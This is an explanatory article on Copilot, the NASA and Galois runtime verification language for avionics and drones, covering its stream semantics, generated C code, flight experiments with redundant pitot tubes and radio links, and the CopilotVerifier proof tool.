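# Copilot, the runtime verification language built by Galois and NASA

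## The problem Copilot addresses and how a monitor works

Copilot is an open-source programming language for writing monitors, small programs that run alongside the software of an aircraft, drone or other machine and raise an alarm when a stated property fails. Galois, a software company in Portland, Oregon, and the National Institute of Aerospace in Hampton, Virginia, began work on it in 2008 under a NASA contract. Alwyn Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center and Ivan Perez of NASA's Ames Research Center now maintain it. Galois still contributes, and Perez credited two people from the company with making the January 2026 release possible. The language is unrelated to GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot.

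Copilot uses runtime verification, which checks a stated property against a system's behaviour while the system runs. Testing and formal verification take place before the system goes into service. Testing runs the software on chosen cases and shows that it behaves correctly on those. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible execution, but most software is too large for it and the work needs very specialised people, as Perez, Goodloe and Dedden note in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot*. Runtime verification detects violations only in the current execution, ideally early enough for other code to bring the system into a safe state.

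### One failure in a billion hours

A civil aviation standard motivated the project. Under this standard, a catastrophic fault in an airliner's electronics should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2011) explain in *Copilot*, the final report on the NASA contract, that this limit keeps the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the fleet acceptably small, given a reasonable fleet size, the hours each aircraft flies in its lifetime and the number of critical subsystems on board.

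Testing cannot establish such a rate, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey from the start of the project, explains that engineers would have to run too many tests. The 2011 report cites a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, which showed that testing alone cannot verify software of this kind.

Large systems are hard to prove correct in full. Critical systems may contain millions of lines of code, while the largest full proof of correctness that the 2011 report could cite covered roughly ten thousand. *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the report, adds that this proof took 20 engineer-years. Even if effort grew only in proportion to the code, a million lines would take 2,000 engineer-years. In *Copilot 3*, Perez, Dedden and Goodloe (2020) still considered proof of an entire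 system impractical and gave two further reasons. Engineers normally prove properties of a model of the system, so the results may not hold if the model is inaccurate. Autonomous vehicles also increasingly depend on machine learning, which is poorly suited to this sort of proof.

Goodloe and Pike's survey describes a Boeing 777 incident that shows certified, well-tested software can still contain faults. In June 2001 an accelerometer in the aircraft's inertial unit failed but kept sending high readings. The software disregarded it and used the others. A maintenance computer stored the record of the failure, but the unit did not check that computer's memory on starting up, so every power cycle hid the fault again. On 1 August 2005, shortly after the aircraft had left Perth as Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, another accelerometer failed and the software began using the one that had failed in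 2001. The nose pitched up and the airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned to Perth with nobody hurt. Certification tests were unlikely to include that sequence of events.

None of this proves that monitors reduce a system's chance of failure to one in a billion either. Goodloe and Pike called it an open question whether monitoring makes safety-critical embedded systems more reliable at all, and the Copilot project set out to answer it.

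### Four constraints, and why Copilot samples

A monitor on an aircraft can do damage of its own, by slowing down the program it checks or by crashing. The designers therefore set four constraints:

- Functionality: the monitor must not change what the monitored program does, unless that program has already violated the specification.
- Certifiability: adding the monitor must not make it onerous to certify the monitored program again, for instance under DO-178B, a standard for avionics software.
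- Timing: the monitor must not disturb the program's schedule. Copilot is for hard real-time systems, in which missing a deadline counts as a failure.
- Size, weight and power: the monitor must fit into what the hardware can spare, which may be a few kilobytes of memory.

Runtime verification tools commonly address functionality, but Copilot differed from the other tools of its day in how it handled certifiability and timing. Most of those tools inserted checking code into the monitored program. RMOR, an early framework for C programs, needed a probe wherever the program updated its state. Such probes miss very little, but they alter the program's timing and sometimes its control flow, and they change source code that has already been certified.

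Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2010) introduced the language in *Copilot*. A Copilot monitor leaves the program's source code unchanged and reads its global variables at fixed intervals. It can run in a free slot of the program's schedule or on a separate processor. Pike and colleagues say that keeping the monitor in a separate module may make recertifying the program less onerous, but they do not promise that it removes the need.

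A monitor that samples a variable can raise false alarms and miss real errors. Suppose the variable should repeat the values 0, 1, 1. If it does but the monitor skips the second 0, the monitor records 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If the variable instead wrongly takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the monitor reads the first 1 twice, the monitor records 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and misses the error.

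Pike and colleagues deal with half of this problem by requiring the monitor and the program to share a clock and a fixed periodic schedule. Any bad sequence that the monitor records then indicates a real fault, whether in the program, in the monitor or in their synchronisation. The monitor can still miss a violation if a variable leaves its permitted range just after one sample and returns before the next. The designers accepted this because hard real-time programs mostly deliver signals at a predictable rate, and the properties of interest mostly concern those signals. That reasoning seems fair for air pressure or altitude, which change slowly compared with the sampling rate, but weaker for faults that appear as a brief change in a status flag.

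### The thermostat specification

A Copilot user writes a specification that states what conditions to watch and what functions to call when they hold. Copilot is a library for Haskell, a general-purpose functional programming language, so a specification is also a Haskell program.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses a thermostat as its running example. The thermostat reads a temperature probe and averages five values. It calls the function `heaton` when the average drops below 18 degrees Celsius and `heatoff` when it rises above 21.

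Everything in the language is a stream, an infinite sequence of values of one type, with one value for each tick. A tick is one step of the monitor. The first stream in the thermostat comes from outside:

`temp = extern "temperature" Nothing`

The word `extern` makes a stream out of a variable in the surrounding C program, here one named `temperature`, by sampling it once per tick. (`Nothing` marks the place where the author could supply invented readings for a simulation.) The probe delivers a byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, which stands for a temperature between −50 and 100 degrees. The next definition converts it:

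`ctemp = (unsafeCast temp * constant (150.0/255.0)) - constant 50.0`

`unsafeCast` converts the byte to a decimal number and, despite its name, loses no information in this direction. `constant 50.0` is the stream 50, 50, 50 and so on. Multiplication and subtraction work pointwise, so the value of `ctemp` at any tick depends on the values of the other streams at that tick.

An average over several readings needs some memory of the past, and two operators provide it. The operator `++` puts a fixed list of values in front of a stream and so delays it. If `x` is the stream 10, 10, 10 and so on, then `[5,6,7] ++ x` is 5, 6, 7, 10, 10 and so on. `drop` does the opposite: `drop 2` applied to that result gives 7, 10, 10 and so on. The thermostat uses both, though `drop` is out of sight inside the library function `sum`:

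`avgTemp = (sum window (replicate window 19.5 ++ ctemp)) / fromIntegral window`

`window` is 5, so `replicate window 19.5` is a list of five 19.5s, which stand in for past readings before the probe has supplied any. At each tick, `sum` adds five neighbouring values of the delayed stream, and the division turns the total into an average.

Two triggers complete the specification. A trigger pairs a condition with an outside function, and the monitor calls that function at every tick at which the condition is true:

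`trigger "heaton" (avgTemp < 18.0) [arg avgTemp]`

The trigger for `heatoff` has the same form, with the condition `avgTemp > 21.0`. The bracketed argument at the end passes the current average to the function. In a safety monitor, the condition describes the violation, so someone who wants a voltage to stay below 10 writes a trigger that fires at 10 or more.

Functions such as `heaton` are handlers, which the user writes in C. They determine what the system does, such as writing a line to a log or shutting down an engine. Copilot does not help the user choose that response. In 2011, Pike and colleagues called this problem critical and listed it among those they had not addressed.

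Ticks are also the language's only built-in measure of time. The 2010 paper gives the example of an engine that must shut off if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. With a sample every 0.1 seconds, the specification compares values two ticks apart. If an engineer later changes the interval to 0.05 seconds, the same specification still compiles but checks for a rise within 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2. Similarly, the thermostat's five-sample window may span five seconds or half a second, depending on the sampling interval.

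### No value from the future

`drop` skips ahead in a stream, but a live sensor's later readings are not yet available. Copilot therefore does not allow a value to depend on a future one. The compiler reports an error for `drop 1 temp` and for any `drop` that reaches past the list prepended to a stream.

Pike and colleagues stated the rule in 2010 as a piece of arithmetic. Draw an arrow from each stream to every stream or sampled variable that appears in its definition. Each arrow has a weight: add k for a `drop k`, subtract the length of the list for a `++`, and where a definition combines several expressions take the largest result. A specification is well formed if

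- no path that ends in a sampled variable has a positive total weight, and
- every loop has a negative total weight.

In the thermostat, the average uses values up to four places ahead in the delayed stream, which gives +4. The delayed stream has five values before the sensor's readings, which gives −5. The total is −1, so the specification passes. This total also means that the newest reading in the average is always one tick old.

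A loop is allowed if it refers back to earlier values. `counter = [1] ++ (counter + 1)` has a loop of weight −1 and yields 1, 2, 3 and so on. A stream that equals its own negation has a loop of weight 0 and fails the test, as it should, because no sequence of values satisfies the definition. The test is somewhat stricter than necessary, because it also rejects a stream defined as "itself or true", which has exactly one solution, the stream that is always true.

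### From the specification to C

Running the Haskell program translates the specification into a smaller language called Copilot Core, and then into C. The translation into Core replaces the helpers `window`, `ctemp` and `avgTemp` with their definitions. The thermostat becomes one delayed stream, `s0`, with its five initial values, and two triggers whose conditions contain the full sum, `s0 + drop 1 s0` and so on up to `drop 4 s0`. The fraction 150/255 becomes 0.5882353. At this stage Copilot also checks that every stream depends only on a finite stretch of the past.

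The length of that finite stretch determines how much memory the C program needs. Each stream with a history becomes a ring buffer, an array of fixed length with an index that marks the oldest value. The array for `s0` has five places. The program reads the value i places ahead from position (index + i) mod 5. To store a new value, it overwrites the oldest one and moves the index forward by one, returning to the start after the fifth place. A stream without a history needs no buffer, because the program computes its current value each time it is needed.

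One function, `step`, advances the monitor by one tick. Perez and colleagues list its four actions in order:

1. Copy the external variables.
2. Check every trigger and call the handlers whose conditions are true.
3. Write the new values into the buffers.
4. Advance the indexes.

Without the copying, a reading could have two different values within a single tick if the processor were interrupted during a step and the sensor variable changed before the step resumed.

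The generated code contains no loops or recursion, and it never requests memory while it runs. The thermostat needs room for five numbers and an index, however long it operates. The time each step takes is bounded for much the same reason. In 2011 Pike and colleagues wrote that the code had a single path of control, so the longest possible run of a step took as long as an ordinary one. The thermostat's C code has one short branch per trigger, which hardly changes the timing. Handlers and the processor affect timing more in practice. Handlers run inside `step`, so a slow handler makes the whole step slow, whatever Copilot guarantees about its own code. The 2010 paper also warns that processor features such as a cache can break hard real-time guarantees.

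To turn the generated C code into a complete program, the user supplies the sensor variable, the handlers and code that calls `step` at each tick. The project later built a tool, CopilotVerifier, to prove case by case that the C code matches its specification.

### Running the example by hand

Suppose the probe's first two readings are the bytes 150 and 95. The conversion turns 150 into about 38.2 degrees (150 × 0.5882353 − 50) and 95 into about 5.9 degrees. The buffer initially holds five values of 19.5.

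| Call of `step` | Average at the check | Handler called | Value stored afterwards | Buffer after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | none | 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 |
| 2 | 23.2 | `heatoff` | 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 |
| 3 | 20.5 | none | third reading | 38.2, 5.9, third reading, 19.5, 19.5 |

On the first call the probe reads 38.2 degrees, but `step` checks the triggers before it stores the new sample, so the average is still 19.5 and neither handler runs. On the second call the average is (38.2 + 4 × 19.5) / 5, or 23.2, which is above 21, so the monitor calls `heatoff` with 23.2 as its argument. By the third call the cold reading has brought the average down to 20.5, which is between the two thresholds, so neither handler runs.

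The alarm thus comes one tick after the reading that caused it. This delay follows from the weight of −1 in the specification, not from a compiler error. To make each reading count immediately, an author could keep four past values and add `ctemp` as the fifth. Averaging can also keep a low reading from triggering the monitor. On the third call, the newest reading in the average is 5.9 degrees, far below the 18-degree threshold, but the monitor does not call `heaton` because the average still includes the earlier 38.2. If the other four values were 19.5, the average would be about 16.8 and the monitor would switch the heating on.

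### Libraries and ancestors

Copilot comes with libraries of ready-made streams, so users don't have to build every property out of `++` and `drop`. The temporal-logic library has operators for statements about time, such as `alwaysBeen`, which is true as long as a condition has held at every tick so far. It also has versions of these operators that take explicit time limits and a clock. The voting library uses an algorithm by Robert Boyer and J Moore to find the value that more than half of a set of redundant sources agree on. The clock library provides Boolean streams that become true at a regular interval, for properties that don't need checking at every tick.

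The stream style is older than Copilot. Lustre, a 1987 language for programming synchronous systems, expressed embedded software as equations between streams. LOLA, from 2005, used such equations for monitoring. Copilot's definition of what a specification means comes from LOLA. It requires that, for fixed input streams, the inputs up to a given tick uniquely determine the value of every other stream at that tick.

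## The first test flights, 2010 and 2011

Copilot began as a three-year research project, led by Lee Pike of Galois, to detect failures in commercial avionics during flight. In *Galois awarded NASA research contract*, Pike named César Muñoz of the National Institute of Aerospace as co-lead and Alwyn Goodloe, then at the same institute, as research scientist. NASA's Aviation Safety Program Office funded the project under contract NNL08AD13T, according to Pike and Goodloe's early project poster, *Monitoring Distributed Hard Real-Time Systems*.

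In *Monitor Synthesis*, Pike, Goodloe and Muñoz (2008) proposed trying their monitors on two communication networks for critical systems, NASA's SPIDER and a commercial product called TTEthernet. The final report's case studies were instead an airspeed system and a drone's radio link.

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot tubes, small probes that face the oncoming air. The difference between the total pressure in the tube and the static pressure of the surrounding air gives the speed. *RV for Ultra-Critical Systems* (Pike, Niller and colleagues, 2011) lists five fatal accidents between 1974 and 2009 that involved failures of these probes and killed 564 people. In one of them, the 1996 crash of Aeroperú Flight 603, somebody had left tape over the static port.

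### Six flights in August 2010

Copilot first flew in August 2010, from a private airfield in Smithfield, Virginia, on a radio-controlled aircraft that NASA Langley used for experiments. According to Galois's account, by Pike and colleagues, the aircraft had one pitot tube on the wing and four small processors in the hull. One processor read the tube and sent the value to the other three, which exchanged their copies and voted. The team occasionally injected faults in software by sending wrong values to some of the processors.

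The team wrote this voting system in C and in Atom, another Haskell-based language that generates C. Copilot monitors checked it for sensor values that changed too abruptly, votes in which no value had a majority, and processors whose votes produced different results. *Monitor Synthesis for Software Health Management* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2011) gives 12 metres per second as the threshold for an abrupt change in airspeed.

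The team collected data on six flights and reported that the monitors did not disturb the sensor system's timing. Their account gives no figures for how many of the injected faults the monitors caught, so it is better evidence that Copilot code can run beside a hard real-time system than that it finds faults reliably. The team also said the fault tolerance was for demonstration only, since all four processors shared one clock and there was only one sensor.

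The 2011 slides include a regretful note for next time that nobody had thought to monitor for a taped pitot tube. A check for abrupt changes could easily miss one, because a tube taped before take-off might give wrong but steady readings for the whole flight.

### Five tubes and four processors

The experiment described in the final report of November 2011 used more sensors, and this time the Copilot code did the voting itself. Pike and colleagues wanted to see whether monitors could "bolt on" fault tolerance to a system that lacked it.

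| | August 2010 | Final report, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitot tubes | 1 | 5 |
| Processors | 4 | 4 |
| Injected faults | Occasional wrong values, in software | One processor always sending false values; tubes blocked by hand |
| Copilot's job | Check a voting system | Carry out the voting and averaging |
| Flights | 6 | 5, and 2 control flights with no tube blocked |

The aircraft was a scaled-down model of the Edge 540, an aerobatic plane, with the five tubes on its wings. Each of the four processors read its own tube and a fifth that all four shared, sampling both 16 times a second. A separate serial cable joined each pair of processors, and a master clock kept them in step. The clock was a single point of failure, and the team noted that a fully fault-tolerant system would need to synchronise several clocks.

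On each of the five flights, one processor sent each of the others a different random value instead of its real reading. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Byzantine faults are harder to deal with than faults in which a processor goes silent or sends the same wrong value to all the others, because the working processors end up with conflicting data. Pike and colleagues trace one such fault, on the Space Shuttle before a launch in May 2008, to a single failed diode.

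Four is the smallest number of processors that can tolerate one such fault. With only three, B might receive one value directly from A and a different one that C relayed as A's, and B could not tell whether A or C was faulty. A fourth processor gives B another copy of the value to break the tie.

### One round of voting

Each round has four steps after the processors read their tubes:

1. Every monitor sends its two readings to the other three, and each of those relays what it received to the remaining two.
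2. Every monitor now has three copies of each other processor's readings, one direct and two relayed, and takes a majority vote over them.
3. For the shared tube, it combines its own reading with the three voted values, discards the lowest and the highest, and averages the two that are left.
4. It puts that average together with its own local reading and the three voted local readings, discards the two lowest and the two highest, and keeps the middle value.

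Some invented numbers show how this works. Let A, B and C be healthy and read the shared tube as 50, 51 and 52, with small differences because each has its own electronics. D is faulty and sends 10 to A, 90 to B and 30 to C. Suppose that D also corrupts whatever it relays. A then has these copies:

| Reading | Direct | Relayed | Relayed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's | 51 | 51 (from C) | 7 (from D) | 51 |
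| C's | 52 | 52 (from B) | 88 (from D) | 52 |
| D's | 10 | 90 (from B) | 30 (from C) | no majority |

The Boyer–Moore voting algorithm makes two passes. The first keeps a candidate and a count. It starts with 10 as the candidate and a count of one. The next vote, 90, is different, so the count drops to zero, and 30 then becomes the candidate. The second pass checks whether the candidate has more than half the votes, and 30 has only one of three.

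The published formula still takes one value from each processor, so A starts with 50, 51, 52 and 30. It discards the lowest and highest, 30 and 52, and averages the other two to get 50.5. C has the same three copies of D's reading in another order, and its first pass may return 90. C would then discard 50 and 90 and get 51.5. D's false values have shifted the results slightly, but they cannot move either one outside the range of the healthy readings.

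The local tubes come next. If A's tube reads 49, the voted values for B and C are 51 and 52, and the candidate for D is 95, then A sorts 49, 50.5, 51, 52 and 95 and keeps the middle value, 51.

### Agreement on a wrong value

Pike and colleagues plotted four cases, all with the faulty processor running. They left the tubes uncovered in the first, capped one local tube in the second, capped one and taped another in the third, and capped one and taped two others in the fourth. In the first three cases, the final values of the three healthy processors stayed close together and the voting masked the faults. At one point the capped tube's reading fell so low that the conversion underflowed and produced a nonsensical number.

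With three of the five tubes blocked, the method could no longer reliably pick a good value. The processors still agreed with one another, but on a wrong value.

In the example above, suppose the local tubes of A, B and C are all blocked and read 8, 12 and 15, while the shared tube still works. A now sorts 8, 12, 15, 50.5 and 95, and the middle value is 15. B and C have almost the same five numbers, so they also arrive at 15. The message exchange and the vote have both worked correctly. They ensure that healthy processors work from the same data, even if every tube on the aircraft is blocked. Whether the shared value matches the real airspeed depends on how many of the sensors are right.

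The vote is guaranteed to give a good result only if at most two of the five final entries are bad. Two blocked tubes and a faulty processor can produce three bad entries, so success in the third case may have depended on which tubes the team had blocked, or on the errors falling on opposite sides of the true value. This limit matters for real aircraft because ice or a maintenance mistake can affect several probes at once, and a vote protects much better against independent failures than against shared ones.

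### Ghost packets on the radio link

The second experiment concerned MAVLink, a protocol for messages between small drones and their ground stations. Each message is sent as a packet containing a start byte (0x55), a byte that gives the length of the contents, four identification bytes, the contents, and a two-byte checksum that lets the receiver detect corruption.

The value 0x55 can also appear as ordinary data inside a packet. If the bytes after it happen to include a plausible length and a matching checksum, they look like a complete packet, which Pike and colleagues call a ghost packet. A receiver that reads the stream from the beginning skips the ghost packet because it is still reading the real one. But if the radio link drops out and comes back partway through a packet, the receiver may process the ghost packet as a real message, and an autopilot could then act on a command that no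 operator gave. Receivers can guard against this by comparing each packet's sequence number with the time.

The Copilot monitor reads one byte per tick and keeps the last 263, enough for the longest possible packet. When it finds a valid packet, it starts a countdown of that packet's length. If a second valid packet begins before the countdown ends, the monitor calls a trigger. This works only if the monitor starts on a real packet rather than a ghost packet.

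The team ran the monitor on about 660 megabytes of logs from several months of ground testing with a real autopilot board, and the trigger fired 32 times, which is close to what chance would produce. In random data, one byte in 256 is 0x55 and one checksum in 65,536 matches, so a ghost packet should begin at about one position in 16.8 million, or 39 times in 660 million bytes. Real flight data are not random, but the comparison suggests that a short checksum can let ghost packets through without any malfunction. The 32 packets could have misled an autopilot, but Pike and colleagues do not report that one obeyed any of them.

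They also ran MAVLink monitors live during three flights of the Edge, on a separate computer that read the autopilot's messages and extracted the aircraft's position. Their plots, dated 25 October 2011, show a smooth path on one flight and small steps on another, where the GPS receiver had lost tracking and updated latitude and longitude less often. They never found out why. The problem was visible in the plot because the trigger logged every position; no Copilot property flagged it.

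### What the authors left unsolved

The airspeed monitor took about 200 lines of Copilot, from which the compiler generated nearly 4,000 lines of C. The MAVLink monitor took about 300 lines of Copilot, plus 350 lines of handwritten supporting C, and the compiler generated about 2,500 lines. Some of this growth is normal for a compact language, but Pike and colleagues also identified a weakness in the design. Haskell functions work as templates that the compiler expands wherever they occur. If `x` stands for `nats + nats`, then `x * x` becomes `(nats + nats) * (nats + nats)`, and the whole Boyer–Moore vote becomes one huge expression. A programmer can mark a subexpression as shared so that the program computes it only once, though that one computation can still be slow.

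MAVLink made this worse because Copilot could not yet handle streams of arrays. The monitor had to treat a packet as a series of separate numbers and, at every tick, compute a checksum for each possible packet length before choosing the right one. A later rewrite added a C generator that supports arrays and structs (C's grouped records). Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024), in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, explain that embedded programs keep almost all the data worth monitoring in these two forms, and that researchers had been writing custom code for every monitor because flight engineers found the old framework too clunky. Even with the new generator, Copilot still expands definitions in full, as the thermostat's C code shows.

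Pike and colleagues also wanted users to be able to write properties in seconds instead of ticks. Their example was a value that must not change by more than 0.5 within one second. The code they printed for it uses 5 instead of 0.5 and reverses the second inequality, so the condition holds only when the difference is −5 or lower. The 2012 journal version by Pike and colleagues repeats the error. The code was an illustration, not flight code, but it shows how easily a specification can go wrong, since a compiler would have turned it into a monitor for the wrong property. Copilot's later temporal operators with explicit time limits partly solve the problem of ticks, provided that the user supplies a clock.

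The journal version adds that, for use in industrial avionics, the DO-178 standard would require tests showing that each condition in the monitor's code can independently change the outcome of a decision. Copilot's tools could not yet measure that, and NASA's safety officials had no reason to ask for such tests at the time. Goodloe and colleagues recall that the project ran like academic research in these years, with many gifted interns, and that the team never argued to flight safety staff that its monitors reduced an identified hazard.

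Copilot left the response to an alarm to the user's handlers, as it still does. In their May 2011 slides, Pike and colleagues described this as an escape to raw C. Random hardware failures and design errors call for different responses, but a monitor that detects a bad value doesn't necessarily show which caused it. Later tools made it easier to connect an alarm to recovery code.

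## Proving that the generated C code matches the specification

The mistyped one-second check was an error in a specification. A monitor can also fail because the compiler translates a correct specification into incorrect C. Scott and colleagues therefore distinguish validation (checking whether the specification matches its author's intent) from verification (checking whether the generated code matches the specification).

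### An alarm with its condition reversed

The 2011 report by Pike and colleagues shows why validation matters. For the engine that must shut off after a rise of more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds, it prints this trigger:

`trigger "over_temp_rise" (overTempRise ==> not running) []`

The arrow `==>` means "implies", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Here, that happens when the temperature has risen too fast and the engine is still running, which is when the alarm should sound. In every other case the condition is true and the trigger fires. Read literally, the printed monitor raises the alarm while the engine is healthy and stops when the engine overheats.

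The report also prints a test program and its output. The temperature starts at 1.1 and grows by 30 per cent before each of ten calls of `step`, and the engine runs throughout. Working through the calls by hand gives these values around the point where the rise first exceeds 2.3 degrees:

| Iteration | Readings compared | Rise | Printed condition | Alarm in the printed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
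| 5 | 2.42 and 4.08 | 1.67 | true | no |
| 6 | 3.14 and 5.31 | 2.17 | true | no |
| 7 | 4.08 and 6.90 | 2.82 | false | yes |
| 8 | 5.31 and 8.97 | 3.66 | false | yes |

The printed condition would set off the alarm on iterations 0 to 6 and not on 7 to 9. The printed output shows the opposite, so the team presumably ran a correct version and printed a different one. The mistake may come from the 2010 paper, where Pike and colleagues wrote the same implication as a property that signalled a failure when it became false. By 2011, triggers fired when their condition became true.

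The journal version by Pike and colleagues corrects the condition to `overTempRise && running`, which fits the output. In the 2011 text, the monitor compared readings two ticks apart with an assumed 0.2 seconds between samples, so it measured the rise over 0.4 seconds. The journal version fixes this by sampling every 0.1 seconds. It also replaces the three initial readings of zero with 500, the engine's maximum temperature. With zeros, an engine that was already hot when the monitor started would have seemed to heat up suddenly.

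No proof about the compiler would have caught the reversed condition, because a perfect compiler would have turned it into C that was wrong in the same way. Copilot's interpreter, which runs a specification on sample inputs without generating C, could have exposed the error. With a steady temperature as input, the alarm would have sounded on the first tick.

Goodloe and colleagues also list simulation and theorem proving as ways to validate a specification. Copilot's theorem-proving tools can show that a specification has a certain property, though the user still has to think of the property. Perez and colleagues removed these tools from version 3 because they depended on unmaintained Haskell packages, but the tools were back by 2024.

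### Earlier checks on the compiler

The original project had little money for checking the compiler, since its main job was to build and fly a monitoring system. In *Experience Report* (2012), Pike, Wegmann and colleagues describe a "do-it-yourself" approach that relied on existing tools.

One tool generated random Copilot programs, compiled each to C, ran it and compared the output with the interpreter's. It tested about 1,000 programs a minute. Bugs usually appeared within the first tens or hundreds of programs, including one in which the interpreter produced a stream's values before it had sampled the variables they depended on. The tool also found small differences in decimal arithmetic between Haskell and C. The team decided these were not bugs and had the tool accept values that were close enough.

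The other check compared the outputs of the two separate C generators that Copilot had at the time. It ran CBMC, a C analysis program from Carnegie Mellon University, on the code both generators produced from the same specification. Unlike random testing, this covered all possible inputs, but only for a fixed number of ticks, ten by default, and the running time grew exponentially with that number. At the 16 samples a second of the airspeed experiment, ten ticks is well under a second of flight. The check would also have missed an error that had the same effect in both generators, because CBMC did not analyse the specification itself.

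### How CopilotVerifier builds a proof

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) presents CopilotVerifier, which compares the C code directly with the specification. It runs after compilation and verifies the code for one specification at a time, an approach known as translation validation. The proof shows that, for any inputs and any number of ticks, the C program calls the same handlers as the specification at each tick, with the same arguments.

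The tool first puts both programs into a common form:

1. Clang, a widely used C compiler, translates the generated C into LLVM bitcode, a simpler language partway between C and machine code.
2. Crucible, a library from Galois, runs the bitcode with symbols in place of numbers and records the results as logical formulas.
3. CopilotTheorem, one of Copilot's own libraries, translates the specification into formulas of the same kind.

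The proof models the specification and the C program as transition systems, which are sets of states with labelled steps between them. A state of the specification consists of the current values in each stream's window, while a state of the C program consists of the ring buffers and their indexes in memory. Each step is labelled with the triggers that fire.

Two states match if the buffers hold the same values as the streams, in the right order. That is, if a stream keeps k values, then at tick n its value at position n + i must equal the buffer's value at position (index + i) mod k, for every i from 0 to k − 1.

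The proof then works by induction. CopilotVerifier checks that the initial states match, and that if the states match before a step, they match after it. Together these checks show that the states match at every tick, however long the monitor runs. A relation between two systems that every step preserves is called a bisimulation.

In the thermostat, the specification and the C code both start with five values of 19.5, which gives five equalities to prove. For the step, let the five values be a, b, c, d and e, and the new temperature be t. The specification's window moves on by one place and becomes b, c, d, e, t. The C code overwrites a with t and moves its index forward, so reading the buffer from the new index also gives b, c, d, e, t. Since the letters could stand for any numbers, this one check applies to every tick.

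The tool breaks the thermostat's proof into 49 goals:

| What each goal establishes | Goals |
|---|---|
| An initial value in the buffer equals the stream's | 5 |
| A value in the buffer still equals the stream's (step) | 10 |
| An array access stays inside the array (step) | 30 |
| `heaton` or `heatoff` fires on both sides together, with equal arguments (step) | 4 |

For the last four goals, CopilotVerifier replaces the handlers with stand-ins that record the condition under which the C code calls them and the argument it passes.

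An SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied, then checks the goals one by one. It searches for values that would make a goal false, and if it shows that there are none, the goal holds for all inputs. The solver proves only the separate goals; Scott and colleagues give a general argument on paper that these goals together establish a bisimulation.

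### Sums that overflow

Some operations have no defined result for certain inputs. If `x` is a signed 32-bit integer, the C expression `x + 42` overflows when the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, and the C standard then allows the program to do anything. To avoid this, `x` must be below 2,147,483,606, which is 2³¹ − 42. The extended paper by Scott and colleagues gives 2,147,483,616, which is 2³¹ − 32. This is probably a slip, since 32 is the number of bits in the integer.

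By default, the proof fails if any input could cause such an error. If the user knows that the surrounding system keeps `x` small enough, they can state this as a property in the specification and tell CopilotVerifier to assume it. The tool also has a more lenient mode, which proves only that the C code performs an undefined operation on the same inputs as the specification does, so a monitor that passes could still crash.

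### The bugs it found

Scott and colleagues developed the tool by running it on the examples in Copilot's test suite, and they cite eight bugs in Copilot that they found this way. Two involved unsafe memory use, four involved incorrect C code, and in two the C code and the specification gave different results. The project has fixed all eight.

One of the mismatches was in `signum`, which gives the sign of a number. In the specification, the signum of 0 was 0, but the C code returned 1. A monitor that used `signum` to tell whether a drone was climbing, level or descending would have treated level flight as a climb.

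Some of the eight bugs are stronger evidence for the tool than others. At least two made a C compiler reject the code, so an engineer would have noticed them without any proof. The `signum` bug and a read beyond the end of a buffer are stronger evidence, because code with those faults can compile and run. Scott and colleagues concede that random testing might have found some of the bugs, but they think it probably would have missed some of the memory errors, one of which had gone unnoticed until 2022.

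The tool has 1,854 lines of code, and the team finished the project in just under a year. That is little effort for this kind of assurance, not counting the work Galois had already put into Crucible.

### Keeping aircraft well clear

Scott and colleagues also tried the tool on a harder monitor, which checks whether a drone is staying "well clear" of another aircraft. The algorithm comes from a 2014 NASA report by Upchurch and colleagues. It uses the other aircraft's position and velocity relative to the drone to predict how close the two will come if neither changes course.

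With s for the horizontal relative position and v for the horizontal relative velocity, the time until their closest approach is

t = −(s · v) / (v · v)

where the dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. Suppose the other aircraft is 3,000 metres ahead and 400 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 100 metres per second. Then s is (3000, 400) and v is (−100, 0). The top of the fraction is 300,000 once the minus sign has cancelled, and the bottom is 10,000, so the closest approach is 30 seconds away. By then the 3,000 metres have shrunk to zero, which leaves the aircraft 400 metres apart.

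The monitor compares these results with thresholds that depend on the drone. If the thresholds were 1,000 metres and 35 seconds, the two aircraft would be in horizontal violation even though they are about three kilometres apart. The alarm also requires a vertical violation, which means the aircraft are too close in altitude or soon will be.

This specification uses only current readings, so the C code needs no ring buffers and the initial states match trivially. The only substantial goal left is to prove that the trigger fires in the specification exactly when the C code calls the handler. The formula is very long, but the solver proved it in under a second.

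The speed is less impressive than it sounds because the solver did no arithmetic. CopilotVerifier normally treats operations on decimal numbers as "uninterpreted", meaning it assumes only that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result. The proof therefore shows that the C code carries out the same multiplications, divisions and square roots as the specification, in the same order. It doesn't show that the specification is correct, and would have succeeded just as easily if the author had left out the minus sign in the formula for t.

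### What the proof takes for granted

Treating arithmetic this way can make the tool reject correct code. The thermostat specification divides 150 by 255 before the number enters a stream, so the specification and the compiled code both contain 0.5882353. If it had divided one constant stream by another, the specification would have kept the division, but Clang would have replaced it with the result. The solver would then have failed to match the two, even though their values are equal. A user can switch to a mode that supports reasoning about basic decimal arithmetic but not functions such as sine.

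Other correct programs fail verification because the step check starts from arbitrary values. For example, a stream that alternates between 1 and 0 is always a safe index into an array of two elements, but CopilotVerifier allows for any number in the buffer, including 7, and cannot prove the access safe. The user has to state that the index is always less than 2. The tool does not check this assumption, so a false one could let a faulty monitor pass.

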